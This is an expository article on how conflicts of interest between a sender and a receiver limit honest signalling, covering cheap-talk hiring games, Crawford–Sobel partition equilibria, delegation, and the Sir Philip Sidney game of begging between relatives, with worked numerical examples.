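# How conflict of interest between sender and receiver limits honest signalling

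## What does it mean for a sender and a receiver to have conflicting interests?

Signalling theory studies how one party's private knowledge reaches another party who has to act on it. A standard example is a chick begging in a nest. A parent bringing food cannot see how hungry each chick is, so it has to judge by their gaping and calling. A hungry chick gains from begging hard, but a chick that has just eaten usually does too, because more food tends to help any chick. If every chick begs as hard as it can, begging no longer varies with hunger, and a parent that feeds the loudest chick does no better than one that picks a chick at random. Selection should then favour parents that ignore begging, and once parents ignore it, chicks gain nothing from it. Yet chicks do beg and parents do respond. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) ask of such cases why senders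 who could profit from exaggerating stay reliable and, if they do not, why receivers go on listening.

### Terms

The chick here is the *sender*, which knows something and sends a signal. The parent is the *receiver*, which sees only the signal and takes an action that affects both. The *state* is the fact that only the sender knows, in this case hunger. A sender's strategy is a rule that assigns signals to states, and a receiver's strategy is a rule that assigns actions to signals. Two such rules form an *equilibrium* when neither party would do better by changing only its own rule. The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the basic model, assumed rational players, but *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes how Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. More successful rules then spread, so the parties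 can reach an equilibrium without reasoning.

*Cheap talk* consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages still have a large indirect effect on payoffs if the listener responds to them. Real begging burns energy and may attract predators, so it is not quite cheap talk, but treating it as cheap talk at first helps separate the effect of the parties' interests from the effects of energy use and predation risk. A sender is *pooling* when it sends the same signal in different states. Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which signals carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

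In this literature, an *honest signal* reliably informs the receiver about the state, whatever the sender intends. Searcy and Nowicki require that some feature of the signal correlate consistently with something the receiver benefits from knowing, as the pitch of a male frog's croak correlates with his size. Because the correlation is never perfect, they borrow a weaker standard, "honest on average", which means that the receiver does better by attending to the signal than by ignoring it. A signal is deceptive when the receiver responds as though some state held, the state does not hold, and the sender benefits from the response. If the sender does not benefit, Searcy and Nowicki call it error. A bird that gives a false alarm and then eats the food the others have abandoned has deceived them, whether or not it can form an intention.

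To put a number on how much a signal conveys, theorists use *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one variable tells about another. It equals the uncertainty about the state before the signal minus the average uncertainty that remains after it:

I(state; signal) = H(state) − H(state | signal)

Suppose half of all chicks are hungry, so H(state), the parent's uncertainty about whether a given chick is hungry, is 1 bit. Every hungry chick begs, and so do half of the full ones. Three quarters of the chicks then beg, and two thirds of those are hungry. This leaves the parent with 0.92 bits of uncertainty about a begging chick and none about a silent one. The average across all chicks is 0.69 bits, so begging conveys 0.31 bits. A parent that feeds only beggars makes the right decision for three quarters of the chicks, compared with half for a parent that ignores begging. Begging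 is therefore honest on average in this nest, although a third of the beggars are not hungry.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, measure mutual information between states and the receiver's acts instead of between states and signals, because a receiver may ignore an informative signal. If acts vary with the state, the sender must have sent information and the receiver must have used it.

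### One game, three sets of preferences

The smallest game that shows the effect of conflicting interests has two equally likely states and two actions. Farrell and Rabin present it as a hiring decision. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. The firm, Rayco, does not, and must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Rayco wants able people in the demanding job and less able people in the undemanding one, where an able person would get bored and perform badly. Sally can say whatever she likes before Rayco decides. In the table, each party gets 1 for an outcome it wants and 0 for one it does not. These payoffs are simpler than Farrell and Rabin's but keep their logic.

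| | High ability, demanding job | High ability, undemanding job | Low ability, demanding job | Low ability, undemanding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayco, in every version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sally, same preferences | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sally, wants the demanding job regardless | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sally, opposed preferences | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

**Same preferences.** If Sally reports her ability truthfully and Rayco acts on the report, neither gains by changing course. Sally would get the wrong job and a payoff of 0 instead of 1 if she said "low" when able or "high" when not. Rayco is certain of her ability once it has heard her, so acting against her report would lower its payoff by 1. The acts match the states perfectly, and her report conveys the full 1 bit. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling, meaning that the sender wants the receiver to believe it if and only if it is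 true. Any words would work, even "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco knew the code.

Shared interests make full information possible but don't guarantee it, because babbling is still an equilibrium here. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, she may as well say anything, and if her words don't depend on what she knows, he is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd as a prediction about people who share a language. Animals start without one, so a population might never reach the informative equilibrium. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, reports that when there are two equally likely states and strategies multiply according to their success, almost every starting mixture evolves into perfect signalling. When one state is much more common than the other, some populations settle on receivers who always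 take the action that suits the common state, which leaves senders no reason to signal.

**A sender who wants the same action in both states.** Now suppose the demanding job pays better, and Sally wants it whatever her ability. If Rayco expects the truth and believes her report, a low-ability Sally gets 0 by telling the truth and 1 by saying "high", so she says "high". Since both types now say "high", Rayco's estimate stays at fifty-fifty, and Rayco has no reason to act on her report.

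A cleverer code would still convey zero bits about Sally's ability. If two messages led to the demanding job with different probabilities, Sally would send the more promising one whether or not she was able, and the other would drop out of use. Every message she sends must therefore lead to the demanding job equally often, so Rayco's action cannot depend on her ability. An able Sally may also suffer from this. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Rayco gains 3 from placing a low-ability worker correctly and only 1 from placing an able one correctly. When it learns nothing, it therefore gives everyone the undemanding job, including an able Sally, who would have got the demanding one if Rayco could have believed her.

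**Opposed preferences.** Finally, suppose an able Sally wants the undemanding job so she can coast, while a less able Sally wants the demanding job for its salary. If Rayco believes her reports, she gains by reversing them. If Rayco takes every report to mean its opposite, she gains by telling the truth, so neither reading is stable. No other code works either. Take the message most likely to win the demanding job and the message least likely to. If their chances differ, only a low-ability Sally sends the first, so Rayco never gives its sender the demanding job. This contradicts the assumption that the first message was more likely to win it. All messages must therefore have the same effect, and again zero bits get through.

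In a zero-sum game, one party's gain is always the other's loss. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states that every equilibrium of such a game gives both parties the same payoffs as babbling, because the receiver can secure its babbling payoff by not listening, and the sender can hold the receiver to that payoff by talking at random. The result requires each gain to equal the other party's loss in size. With three or more actions, it is not enough for the two parties to rank the actions in opposite order.

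### Between agreement and opposition

Most real pairs fall somewhere between these cases. In the nest, a parent and a hungry chick both benefit when the chick is fed, but their interests conflict when the chick has already eaten. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues call senders like the hungry chick consonant and senders like the fed chick dissonant. Even a dissonant chick partly shares its parent's interests, because the food it takes would otherwise go to siblings who share its genes. The literature uses several measures of how far the interests of a sender and a receiver diverge.

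Economists usually measure conflict of interest by the distance between the actions the two parties prefer. Let the state θ be a number, such as Sally's exact ability, and let the action a be a number on the same scale, such as the level of job and pay Rayco sets. In the standard version, the receiver's payoff is −(θ − a)² and the sender's is −(θ + b − a)². The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it higher by b, the *bias*. Sally would like Rayco to overrate her somewhat, but not so much that she ends up in a job she cannot handle. When b is small enough, the sender can still convey some information, but only in coarse categories.

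For animals the natural measure is *relatedness*, k, the weight from 0 to 1 that an animal's evolutionary interest gives to a relative's survival. Suppose a caterpillar is worth x to a begging chick and y to its nestmate. A parent equally related to both does best to feed the one that gains more, so it favours the beggar when x is greater than y. The beggar discounts its nestmate's gain by k, so it does best to take the food when x is greater than ky. Parent and chick therefore disagree only when x falls between ky and y. For full siblings k is one half, so parent and chick disagree over a meal worth 6 to the chick and 10 to its nestmate, because 6 lies between 5 and 10. This range of disagreement disappears at k = 1 and at k = 0 covers every case in which the nestmate needs the food more. How closely related the birds must be for free begging to stay honest is a separate calculation that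 depends on how needy the parties are.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measure common interest by counting disagreements between the sender's and receiver's rankings of actions. In each state, for each pair of actions, they check whether both parties prefer the same one. They then average over the states and rescale, so that 1 means complete common interest and 0 means that the rankings are reversed everywhere. In their example game with three states and three actions, the two parties agree on all three pairs in one state, none in another and one in the remaining state. Agreement on four of nine pairs gives a common interest of about 0.44. The measure does not require states and actions that lie along a line, as the bias does, or payoffs that can be added across individuals, as relatedness does. However, it ignores how strongly either party prefers one action to another.

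In the hiring game, the count is 1 when preferences are shared, one half when Sally always wants the demanding job, and 0 when preferences are opposed. Sally's signal carries 1 bit of information in the first case and 0 bits in the other two. Agreement in half the states lets no information through here because a low-ability Sally can always copy a high-ability one. Where the disagreement lies seems to matter, as well as how much of it there is.

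### How the question developed

Lewis worked out the common-interest game in a dissertation and the 1969 book *Convention*; *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* describes it as a reply to W. V. Quine's scepticism about meaning. Both parties in that game want the same acts, so the sender has no reason to lie. Biologists could not set aside the problem of lying so easily. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's plumage are handicaps, burdens on survival that demonstrate a male's quality, and later extended this into a "handicap principle" that all signals must be costly to be reliable. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that selection favours senders who manipulate receivers, and that biologists might do better to abandon the concept of information. Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*,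 answer that receivers evolve too, and would come to ignore signals that held nothing of use to them. Zahavi's principle won wide acceptance after Alan Grafen published supporting models in 1990, but Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject it, citing later theory in which costs to senders at equilibrium are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Chisausky and colleagues keep handicaps as one mechanism among several and reject only the claim that the principle is universal. The hiring game with shared preferences is a counterexample to that claim, since talk there is both costless and honest. Economists, meanwhile, had treated the degree of conflict as a variable. Thomas Schelling had noted in 1960 that talk works differently under common and opposed interests, and according to Wolitzky the cases in between prompted the model of Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic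 Information Transmission*. They found that the more similar the two parties' preferences are, the more informative signalling can be at equilibrium.

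## How much information survives when the sender wants a slightly different action?

In the squared-loss version of the hiring game, Rayco wants the job level a to equal Sally's ability θ, and Sally wants it to equal θ + b. Every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and both parties know b. Sobel and Crawford solved a more general game, with this "uniform-quadratic" version as their leading example. Later papers often use it because every quantity in it has a formula.

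Rayco cannot commit in advance to how it will respond. After hearing a message, it picks the best level given that message, which with squared losses is the average ability of the people who would send it. The two parties also partly agree, since both want Sally to have a more demanding job if she is more able. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to advice on interest rates. Everyone agrees that a weaker economy calls for lower rates, but some advisers always want them a little lower than the decision maker does.

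### Why full honesty fails

Suppose b is 0.12 and Rayco takes reports at face value. If Sally's ability is 0.50, she wants level 0.62 and gets it by reporting 0.62. Rayco knows her bias, so it starts subtracting 0.12 from every report. Sally's best response is then to add 0.24, Rayco responds by subtracting 0.24, and the inflation never reaches a stable level.

A different code would not help. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, considers any set of messages that would reveal the state exactly. Rayco would set a equal to θ after each message. A Sally of ability 0 would get level 0 by sending her own message and level b by sending the message meant for ability b. She wants level b, so switching raises her payoff from −b² to 0. This holds for any b above 0, however small.

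A biased sender gains from lying only if there is a state close enough to imitate. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, in which full honesty survives if the sender's bias is under 1/8. The smallest available lie raises the action by 1/4, which overshoots her target by more than the truth undershoots it. With a finer grid of states, smaller lies become available and the honest equilibrium eventually fails.

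### Why the sender reports in intervals

Of any two levels that Rayco sets in equilibrium, Sally prefers the one closer to θ + b. At one particular ability she is indifferent between them. She prefers the lower level if her ability is below that point and the higher level if it is above. The abilities that lead to each level therefore form an interval, and Rayco learns from Sally's message only which interval her ability is in. This is called a *partition equilibrium*.

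Wolitzky's proof also shows that the levels cannot be arbitrarily close together. Only people with less ability than the indifferent person choose the lower level. Rayco sets that level at their average ability, so it is never above hers. Her target is b higher than her ability and lies midway between the two levels. The lower level is therefore at least b below the midpoint, so the two levels are at least 2b apart. Only a finite number of levels can fit between 0 and 1, whatever language the parties use.

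The same reasoning fixes the lengths of the intervals. Since all abilities are equally likely, Rayco's best response to an interval is its midpoint. A Sally whose ability falls exactly on a boundary must find the two neighbouring levels equally good, because otherwise people just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. Her target is b above the boundary, so the level above must be 2b further from the boundary than the level below. Each level is half an interval away from the boundary, so the upper interval must be 4b longer than the lower one. With θᵢ as the boundary and θᵢ₋₁ and θᵢ₊₁ as its neighbours, the indifference condition is

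(θᵢ + b) − (θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2 = (θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)/2 − (θᵢ + b)

and it simplifies to

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Claims of high ability are therefore vaguer than admissions of low ability, and this vagueness makes them credible. Someone just below a boundary would like Rayco to overrate her by b. If she claims the next interval up, Rayco groups her with many much abler people and gives her a job more demanding than even she wants.

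With b = 0.12, an equilibrium with two intervals has lengths ℓ and ℓ + 0.48. The lengths must add up to 1, so they are 0.26 and 0.74. Rayco sets level 0.13 when Sally says she is below 0.26 and level 0.63 when she says she is above it. If her ability is exactly 0.26, her target is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both levels. If her ability is 0.20, her target is 0.32, so she truthfully says she is below 0.26 because level 0.13 is closer to her target (0.19 away) than level 0.63 (0.31 away). Three intervals are impossible because even if the first had no length, the other two would have lengths 0.48 and 0.96, which add up to more than 1.

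A more even split would give Rayco more information, but the split would not last. If the boundary were at one half, Rayco would set levels 0.25 and 0.75, and everyone above 0.38 would claim to be in the upper half. Once Rayco adjusted its two levels to that behaviour, everyone above 0.32 would make the claim, and after another adjustment, everyone above 0.29. Each round halves the boundary's remaining distance to 0.26.

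### How many intervals fit

If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, the lengths are ℓ₁, ℓ₁ + 4b, ℓ₁ + 8b and so on, and they add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1). Setting the sum equal to 1 gives

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

The first interval has positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Four intervals require b below 1/24, three require b below 1/12, and two require b below 1/4. At b = 1/4 the lower of the last two intervals has shrunk to nothing, and only babbling remains.

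Even with a bias of 1/4, Sally, like Rayco, wants the job level to rise one for one with her ability, and both would be better off if she could commit to telling the truth. Communication fails because she can't, and because no cutoff is stable at this bias. Wherever the parties put the cutoff, people whose ability lies between half the cutoff and the cutoff also prefer to claim that they are above it. Each round of adjustment therefore halves the cutoff, so it shrinks towards 0.

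### What the vagueness costs

Rayco's expected loss is the variance in ability that remains once it has heard the message. Before any message the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Sally's ability falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the variance inside that interval is ℓ²/12, so the expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. Putting in the lengths gives

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

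The first term is the error that N equal intervals would leave. The second is the extra error that arises because the intervals are unequal. The table applies the formula to the equilibrium with the most intervals.

| Bias b | Intervals N | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Remaining error | Share of initial variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 | 96% |
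| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.0132 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 | 0.0263 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.0352 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.0608 | 27% |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.0784 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% |

The number of intervals is a crude guide to how much Rayco learns. Two intervals remove 58 per cent of the variance at b = 0.12 but only 6 per cent at b = 0.24, where almost everyone is in the upper interval. As b rises, the number of intervals drops in steps, but the error grows smoothly because each interval shrinks to zero width by the time it disappears. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the partitions for the first four biases in the table as a benchmark for language models.

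When b is small, N is close to 1/√(2b), each term of the formula is close to b/6, and the error is about b/3. Halving a small bias therefore roughly halves the error. Even a small bias, though, can make messages much less precise. If Sally wants a level only 0.01 too high and is among the ablest, the most precise thing she can say is that she is in the top 26 per cent of the scale.

Vagueness hurts Sally too. Wolitzky shows that with quadratic payoffs, the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b². Rayco allows for Sally's bias and gets the level right on average, so she cannot raise the average level, and Rayco's errors from lack of information add to her loss. At b = 0.12 her expected loss is 0.0496. If she could commit to the truth, it would be 0.0144, because Rayco would then always set the level 0.12 below her target. She would gain as much as Rayco would from a way to make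 her reports believable.

### Which equilibrium to expect

The table describes the best case. An equilibrium also exists for every smaller number of intervals down to one, which is babbling. In the uniform-quadratic game this follows from the formula for ℓ₁, since a bias small enough for four intervals is also small enough for three. The general game needs a longer proof, and part of the original one was wrong. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, give a counterexample to that part and a repaired proof showing that the theorem is still correct.

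Economists usually assume that the parties play the equilibrium with the most intervals. One reason is that, before Sally learns her ability, she and Rayco both expect to do better in it than in any other. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this reason unconvincing, because Sally already knows her ability when she sends her message and may then prefer a different equilibrium. For example, if b = 0.12 and Sally's ability is 0.38, she wants level 0.50. Babbling gives her exactly that, while the two-interval equilibrium puts her at 0.63. Whenever the game has several equilibria, babbling gives a sender of some ability exactly the action she wants.

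Chen and colleagues add that the usual name, the "most informative" equilibrium, is slightly misleading. With b = 0.04, the two-interval equilibrium has its boundary at 0.42, and the four-interval equilibrium has boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The four-interval equilibrium gives Rayco a smaller average error, but an eavesdropper who cared only whether Sally was above 0.42 would learn more from the two-interval one.

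The standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria do not help either, because they restrict what a receiver may conclude from an unexpected message. When messages don't directly affect payoffs, a babbling sender can use every message at random, so none is unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed a stricter test, which assumes that unused messages are always available and that receivers must sometimes take them literally. When the uniform-quadratic game has more than one equilibrium, they all fail this test.

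Chen and colleagues propose a condition they call "no incentive to separate", which requires that the sender in the lowest state do at least as well in equilibrium as she would if she could reveal that state. With b = 0.12, a Sally of ability 0 wants level 0.12. Under babbling she gets level 0.50, which is 0.38 too high. If Rayco knew her ability, she would get level 0, which is only 0.12 too low, so babbling fails the condition. The two-interval equilibrium satisfies it because she gets level 0.13, only 0.01 above her target.

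The same calculation works for any bias b. The lowest sender gets level ℓ₁/2 and wants level b, so she would rather reveal herself whenever ℓ₁ is greater than 4b. By the formula for ℓ₁, this happens exactly when the game has an equilibrium with one more interval, so the equilibrium with the most intervals is the only one in which she would not rather reveal herself.

Chen and colleagues give several reasons why a confession should matter even though Sally cannot prove it. A sender who is biased upwards would always rather reveal the true state than have the receiver believe it is the lowest, so it is a mild assumption that the receiver may attribute an unexpected message to the lowest state. In some settings, senders can prove that the state is no higher than a certain value. For example, a committee that meets behind closed doors may want the public to think it deliberated for a long time.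 It can stay in the room after it has finished, so the time of its announcement proves only that it deliberated no longer than that. Adding this kind of proof to the game eliminates the equilibria that fail the condition and creates no new ones.

Their other justifications change the game slightly and then shrink that change to zero. One version adds a small chance that the sender is automatically honest and a small chance that the receiver is automatically credulous. In a second version, lying slightly reduces the sender's payoff. The equilibria that remain in the limit satisfy the condition if the sender sends higher messages in higher states and, in the second version, the receiver also responds to higher messages with higher actions. If messages need not rise with the state, the small chance of honesty and credulity can support any of the original equilibria in a game with finitely many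 states, messages and actions.

The main assumption in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) is that both parties treat a "higher" message as meaning a higher state. Under a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic game meets, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies then leaves only the equilibrium with the most intervals. A process in which each party keeps adjusting to the other leads to the same equilibrium. One example is the adjustment at b = 0.12 that began from an even split and moved towards 0.26. The boundary can also approach 0.26 from below. Suppose everyone says "high" and Rayco would take "low" to mean an ability of 0. Then everyone with an ability below 0.13 does better by saying "low". Once Rayco has adjusted, everyone below 0.195 does better by saying "low", and the boundary keeps rising towards 0.26.

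Their result also predicts which words the sender will use. With an upward bias, only the highest messages stay in use. On a five-grade scale from "poor" to "excellent", if Sally had a bias of 0.12, she would say "excellent" if she were above 0.26 and "very good" if she were below it. This exaggeration does not deceive Rayco, which knows that "very good" means she is below 0.26.

These arguments make the equilibrium with the most intervals a sensible benchmark for people who share a language in which words already have an order, but they give less reason to expect it where signals have no prior meaning. Chen and colleagues note that evolutionary arguments are of limited use in selecting among these equilibria, because senders in different states prefer different ones.

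### Handing over the decision

Rayco has an alternative to asking Sally about her ability, which is to let her choose the job level herself. She would always choose θ + b, so Rayco's error would be b in every state and its expected loss b². Ottaviani subtracts this from the loss under communication, and with the correct first term the difference is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3

which is positive whenever N is 2 or more. In this game, then, handing over the decision is better for the receiver than cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys anything. At b = 0.12, delegation removes 83 per cent of the initial variance and communication 58 per cent. At b = 0.01, Rayco's loss is 0.0001 if Sally decides and 0.0033 if she advises. Sally prefers delegation too, since she always gets the level she wants.

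When b is between 0.25 and 1/(2√3), or about 0.29, Sally's messages can't convey any information to Rayco, but Rayco still does better by delegating the decision to her than by choosing level 0.50 for everyone. Her choices are consistently too high, but they vary with her ability, and Rayco gains more from this variation than it loses from the bias.

The gain depends on Rayco keeping its promise to accept Sally's choice. When Sally picks 0.62, Rayco can infer that her ability is 0.50 and would like to lower the level. If it could, her choice would be just another message, and she would have the same reason to inflate it as before. Ottaviani describes delegation as a simple and credible way for the receiver to commit to an action it will later regret.

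A receiver that can commit does better than plain delegation by setting a limit. In this game the best rule lets Sally choose any level up to 1 − b, as Ottaviani reports from earlier work by Bengt Holmström. The cap binds only when her ability is above 1 − 2b, and it reduces Rayco's loss from b² to b² − (4/3)b³. At b = 0.25, where cheap talk conveys nothing, a capped choice removes half of the initial variance. When b is small, the cap adds very little, so plain delegation is close to the best Rayco can do.

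Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, extends the comparison well beyond the uniform-quadratic game. A principal prefers delegating the decision to a better-informed agent over communicating with that agent, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a right of veto typically leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. In some cases it is best to give the decision to an intermediary. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice between communication and delegation as one between losing information and losing control.

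### What depends on the uniform-quadratic form

Sobel and Crawford's central result is that every equilibrium sorts the states into intervals, and that the number of intervals has an upper limit. The result holds if payoffs are smooth, each party has a single best action in every state, higher states call for higher actions, and the sender always wants an action higher than the receiver does by at least some minimum amount. It does not require uniformly distributed states or squared losses. The upper limit relies on the minimum gap, which keeps the receiver's actions apart. If the bias varies with the state and vanishes somewhere, that argument fails at that point.

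Some of the other results also need the regularity condition that Gordon and colleagues use. If two sequences of boundaries start from the same point and one has a longer first interval, all its later boundaries must also be further along. Under this condition, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals, and both parties expect to do better with more intervals. The finding that the receiver gains as preferences become more similar also requires further assumptions of this kind, and it assumes that the parties play the equilibrium with the most intervals.

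The specific numbers generalize least. The 4b step, the formula for N, the limit at b = 1/4 and the error formula all require both uniform states and squared losses. If some abilities were more common than others, Rayco's best response to an interval would no longer be its midpoint, and the step from one interval to the next would change. A sender with a bias of 0.25 in some other game might still convey something useful. The only result that holds for every distribution, given quadratic payoffs, is that the sender's loss exceeds the receiver's by b².

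The advantage of delegation also depends on the setting. Deimen and Szalay (2024) study a game in which states can be arbitrarily extreme and disagreement grows with the size of the adjustment the state calls for. Stretching the distribution of states to raise its variance makes both communication and delegation worse but does not change which is better. Heavier tails make communication worse relative to delegation.

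The calculations also assume a receiver sophisticated enough to discount the sender's report. Ottaviani considers a sender facing a population in which a share p of receivers are sophisticated and the rest do whatever the message recommends. The sender cannot tell them apart. In one equilibrium, she reports θ + b/(1 − p) and so reveals the state exactly. She does not inflate further because a higher report would push the credulous receivers too far past the action she wants. With b = 0.12 and half the receivers credulous, she adds 0.24 to every report. The sophisticated half subtract it and make no error, while the credulous half overshoot by 0.24. The average loss across all receivers is 0.0288, lower than the 0.0352 if all were sophisticated. The result requires that she can report numbers above 1. Chen and colleagues point out that, in related models where messages stop at the top of the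 scale, senders in the highest states all send the highest message.

*Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) challenges the conclusion that a small conflict leaves communication precise. Suppose Sally and Rayco agree on the ideal level for every ability, so b is 0, and their losses are proportional to the size of the error instead of its square. Rayco minds errors in either direction equally, but Sally minds a level that is too low twice as much as one that is too high. If Rayco knows only that her ability is in some interval, it picks the midpoint, while Sally would prefer a higher level to reduce the risk of being placed too low. This disagreement is proportional to the interval's length, so each interval is twice as long as the one below it. In the quadratic game, each would be longer by a fixed amount. The top interval covers at least half the scale, however many intervals there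 are.

If Sally knows her ability exactly, a fully honest equilibrium also exists, since the two then agree on what to do. Dilmé shows that this equilibrium disappears if her knowledge of her ability is even slightly noisy or she is even slightly biased. Every equilibrium is then substantially coarse, no matter how small the noise or bias. The result depends on losses that have a kink at the ideal action, which Crawford and Sobel's smoothness assumption rules out. With such losses, a large part of the information can be lost even when b is close to zero.

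## How closely related must two animals be for a free signal of need to stay honest?

Signalling can stay fully honest despite some conflict of interest when the sender has so few possible states that any lie must be a large one. In 1991 the biologist John Maynard Smith used a two-state game to study signals of need between relatives. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century English statesman who, wounded in battle, gave his water to a comrade whose need he thought greater. In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997) work out when the game has an honest equilibrium and whether honesty is worth its cost.

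### Two states of need

The sender in this game is a *signaller*. A share m of signallers are needy and the rest are healthy. The receiver is a *donor*, which holds a resource that only one of them can consume. Whoever consumes it survives for certain. Going without it lowers the chance of survival by n for a needy signaller, by a smaller amount h for a healthy one, and by d for the donor. The signaller can stay silent or send a signal, which lowers its chance of survival by c whatever the donor does. The donor sees only whether the signaller sent a signal, and then gives the resource away or keeps it.

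Each party's payoff is its own chance of survival plus k times the other's. If the donor gives to a needy signaller, the donor's payoff changes by kn − d and the signaller's by n − kd. For a healthy signaller, h replaces n. Kinship can produce these payoffs, but Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that the game also fits a mated pair, since each has a stake in the other's survival.

Suppose signallers signal only when needy, and donors give only when they see a signal. The donor has no reason to change if giving pays when the signaller is needy (kn ≥ d) and does not pay when it is healthy (kh ≤ d). Dividing by k puts both requirements on one line:

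n ≥ d/k ≥ h

The signaller gives up c by signalling, and if it gets the resource it also gives up kd through the harm to its relative. It has no reason to change if the resource is worth this total to a needy signaller but not to a healthy one:

n ≥ c + kd ≥ h

The right-hand half of this condition sets the minimum cost that keeps signals honest, h − kd. A healthy signaller that lies gains h and loses kd, so the signal must cost at least the difference. If kd is at least h, the harm to the donor is enough to deter lying, and the signal can be free.

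The table works through an example in which n = 0.9, h = 0.2 and d = 0.3.

| Relatedness k | Signaller wants the resource if its need exceeds kd | Donor wants to give if the need exceeds d/k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.40 | Free signals are honest |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Honest signals must cost at least 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 1.20 | The donor never gives |

The signaller and donor disagree about any need between kd and d/k, and this range widens as relatedness falls. At k = 0.75 it runs from 0.225 to 0.40. A healthy signaller's need of 0.2 is below the range and a needy signaller's need of 0.9 is above it, so the two agree in both states. At k = 0.5 the healthy signaller's need falls inside the range, and a healthy signaller would lie if signals were free. At k = 0.25 the needy signaller's need also falls inside the range, because the donor would give only to prevent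 a loss larger than certain death.

A free signal is therefore honest only if k is at least h/d, so that healthy signallers stay silent, and at least d/n, so that the donor responds to needy ones. In the example these thresholds are 0.67 and 0.33, so k must be at least 0.67. This minimum changes with the gains and losses involved. If h were 0.05, free signals would be honest at any relatedness above 0.33. If h were above 0.3, they could not be honest at any relatedness, because a healthy signaller would gain more than the donor lost. Free signals between full siblings, or between a parent and its offspring (k = 0.5), are honest if a healthy signaller gains no more than half of what the donor loses and a needy one gains at least twice what the donor loses.

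### Whether honesty is worth its cost

The game also always has an equilibrium without signals. The donor then learns nothing about need, so it compares d with k times the average need, k(mn + (1 − m)h), and gives either to everyone or to nobody. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare each party's payoff in this equilibrium with its payoff when signals are honest and cost only the minimum needed to keep them honest.

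If k = 0.5 and 40 per cent of signallers are needy, the average need is 0.48. Half of that is 0.24, which is less than the 0.3 a donor loses by giving, so an uninformed donor keeps the resource. If each signal takes 0.05 from the signaller, honest signalling raises the signaller's expected payoff by 0.28 and the donor's by 0.05.

If instead 95 per cent of signallers are needy and nothing else changes, the average need rises to 0.865, so an uninformed donor gives to everyone. With honest signals, nearly every signaller loses 0.05 so that the donor can avoid giving to the healthy 5 per cent. Both do worse than they would without signals, the signaller by 0.05 and the donor by about 0.014.

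The least cost is the same in both populations because it depends only on what a healthy signaller would gain by lying. The number of healthy signallers affects the value of the information but not this cost, so even a very rare type can force a high cost on everyone else.

The two parties can also disagree about whether signalling is worthwhile. At k = 0.35, with 40 per cent of signallers needy, an uninformed donor keeps the resource. For signals to be honest, each must reduce the signaller's fitness by 0.095. A needy signaller gains 0.70 from honest signalling, but the donor loses about 0.02 each time it meets one. Once a needy signaller has signalled, the donor does better to give than to refuse, but it would have done better still if the signaller had never signalled, because it bears 0.35 of every loss its relative suffers.

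Neither party can escape a bad honest equilibrium alone. If a needy signaller stays silent, the donor assumes it is healthy and keeps the resource. If the donor stops responding, signalling still reduces the signallers' fitness. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this to a coordination problem in which both parties must switch together, but the signaller has no way to announce that its silence no longer means good health.

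### Signals too cheap to force honesty

Suppose k = 0.5 and the signal costs 0.02, less than the 0.05 that honesty requires. If donors respond to every signal, every healthy signaller gains by lying. Once they all lie, a signal no longer shows who is needy, and with 40 per cent of signallers needy, donors do best to keep the resource. When donors stop giving, nobody gains from signalling, and the lying dies out. If the needy go on signalling, donors again gain by responding.

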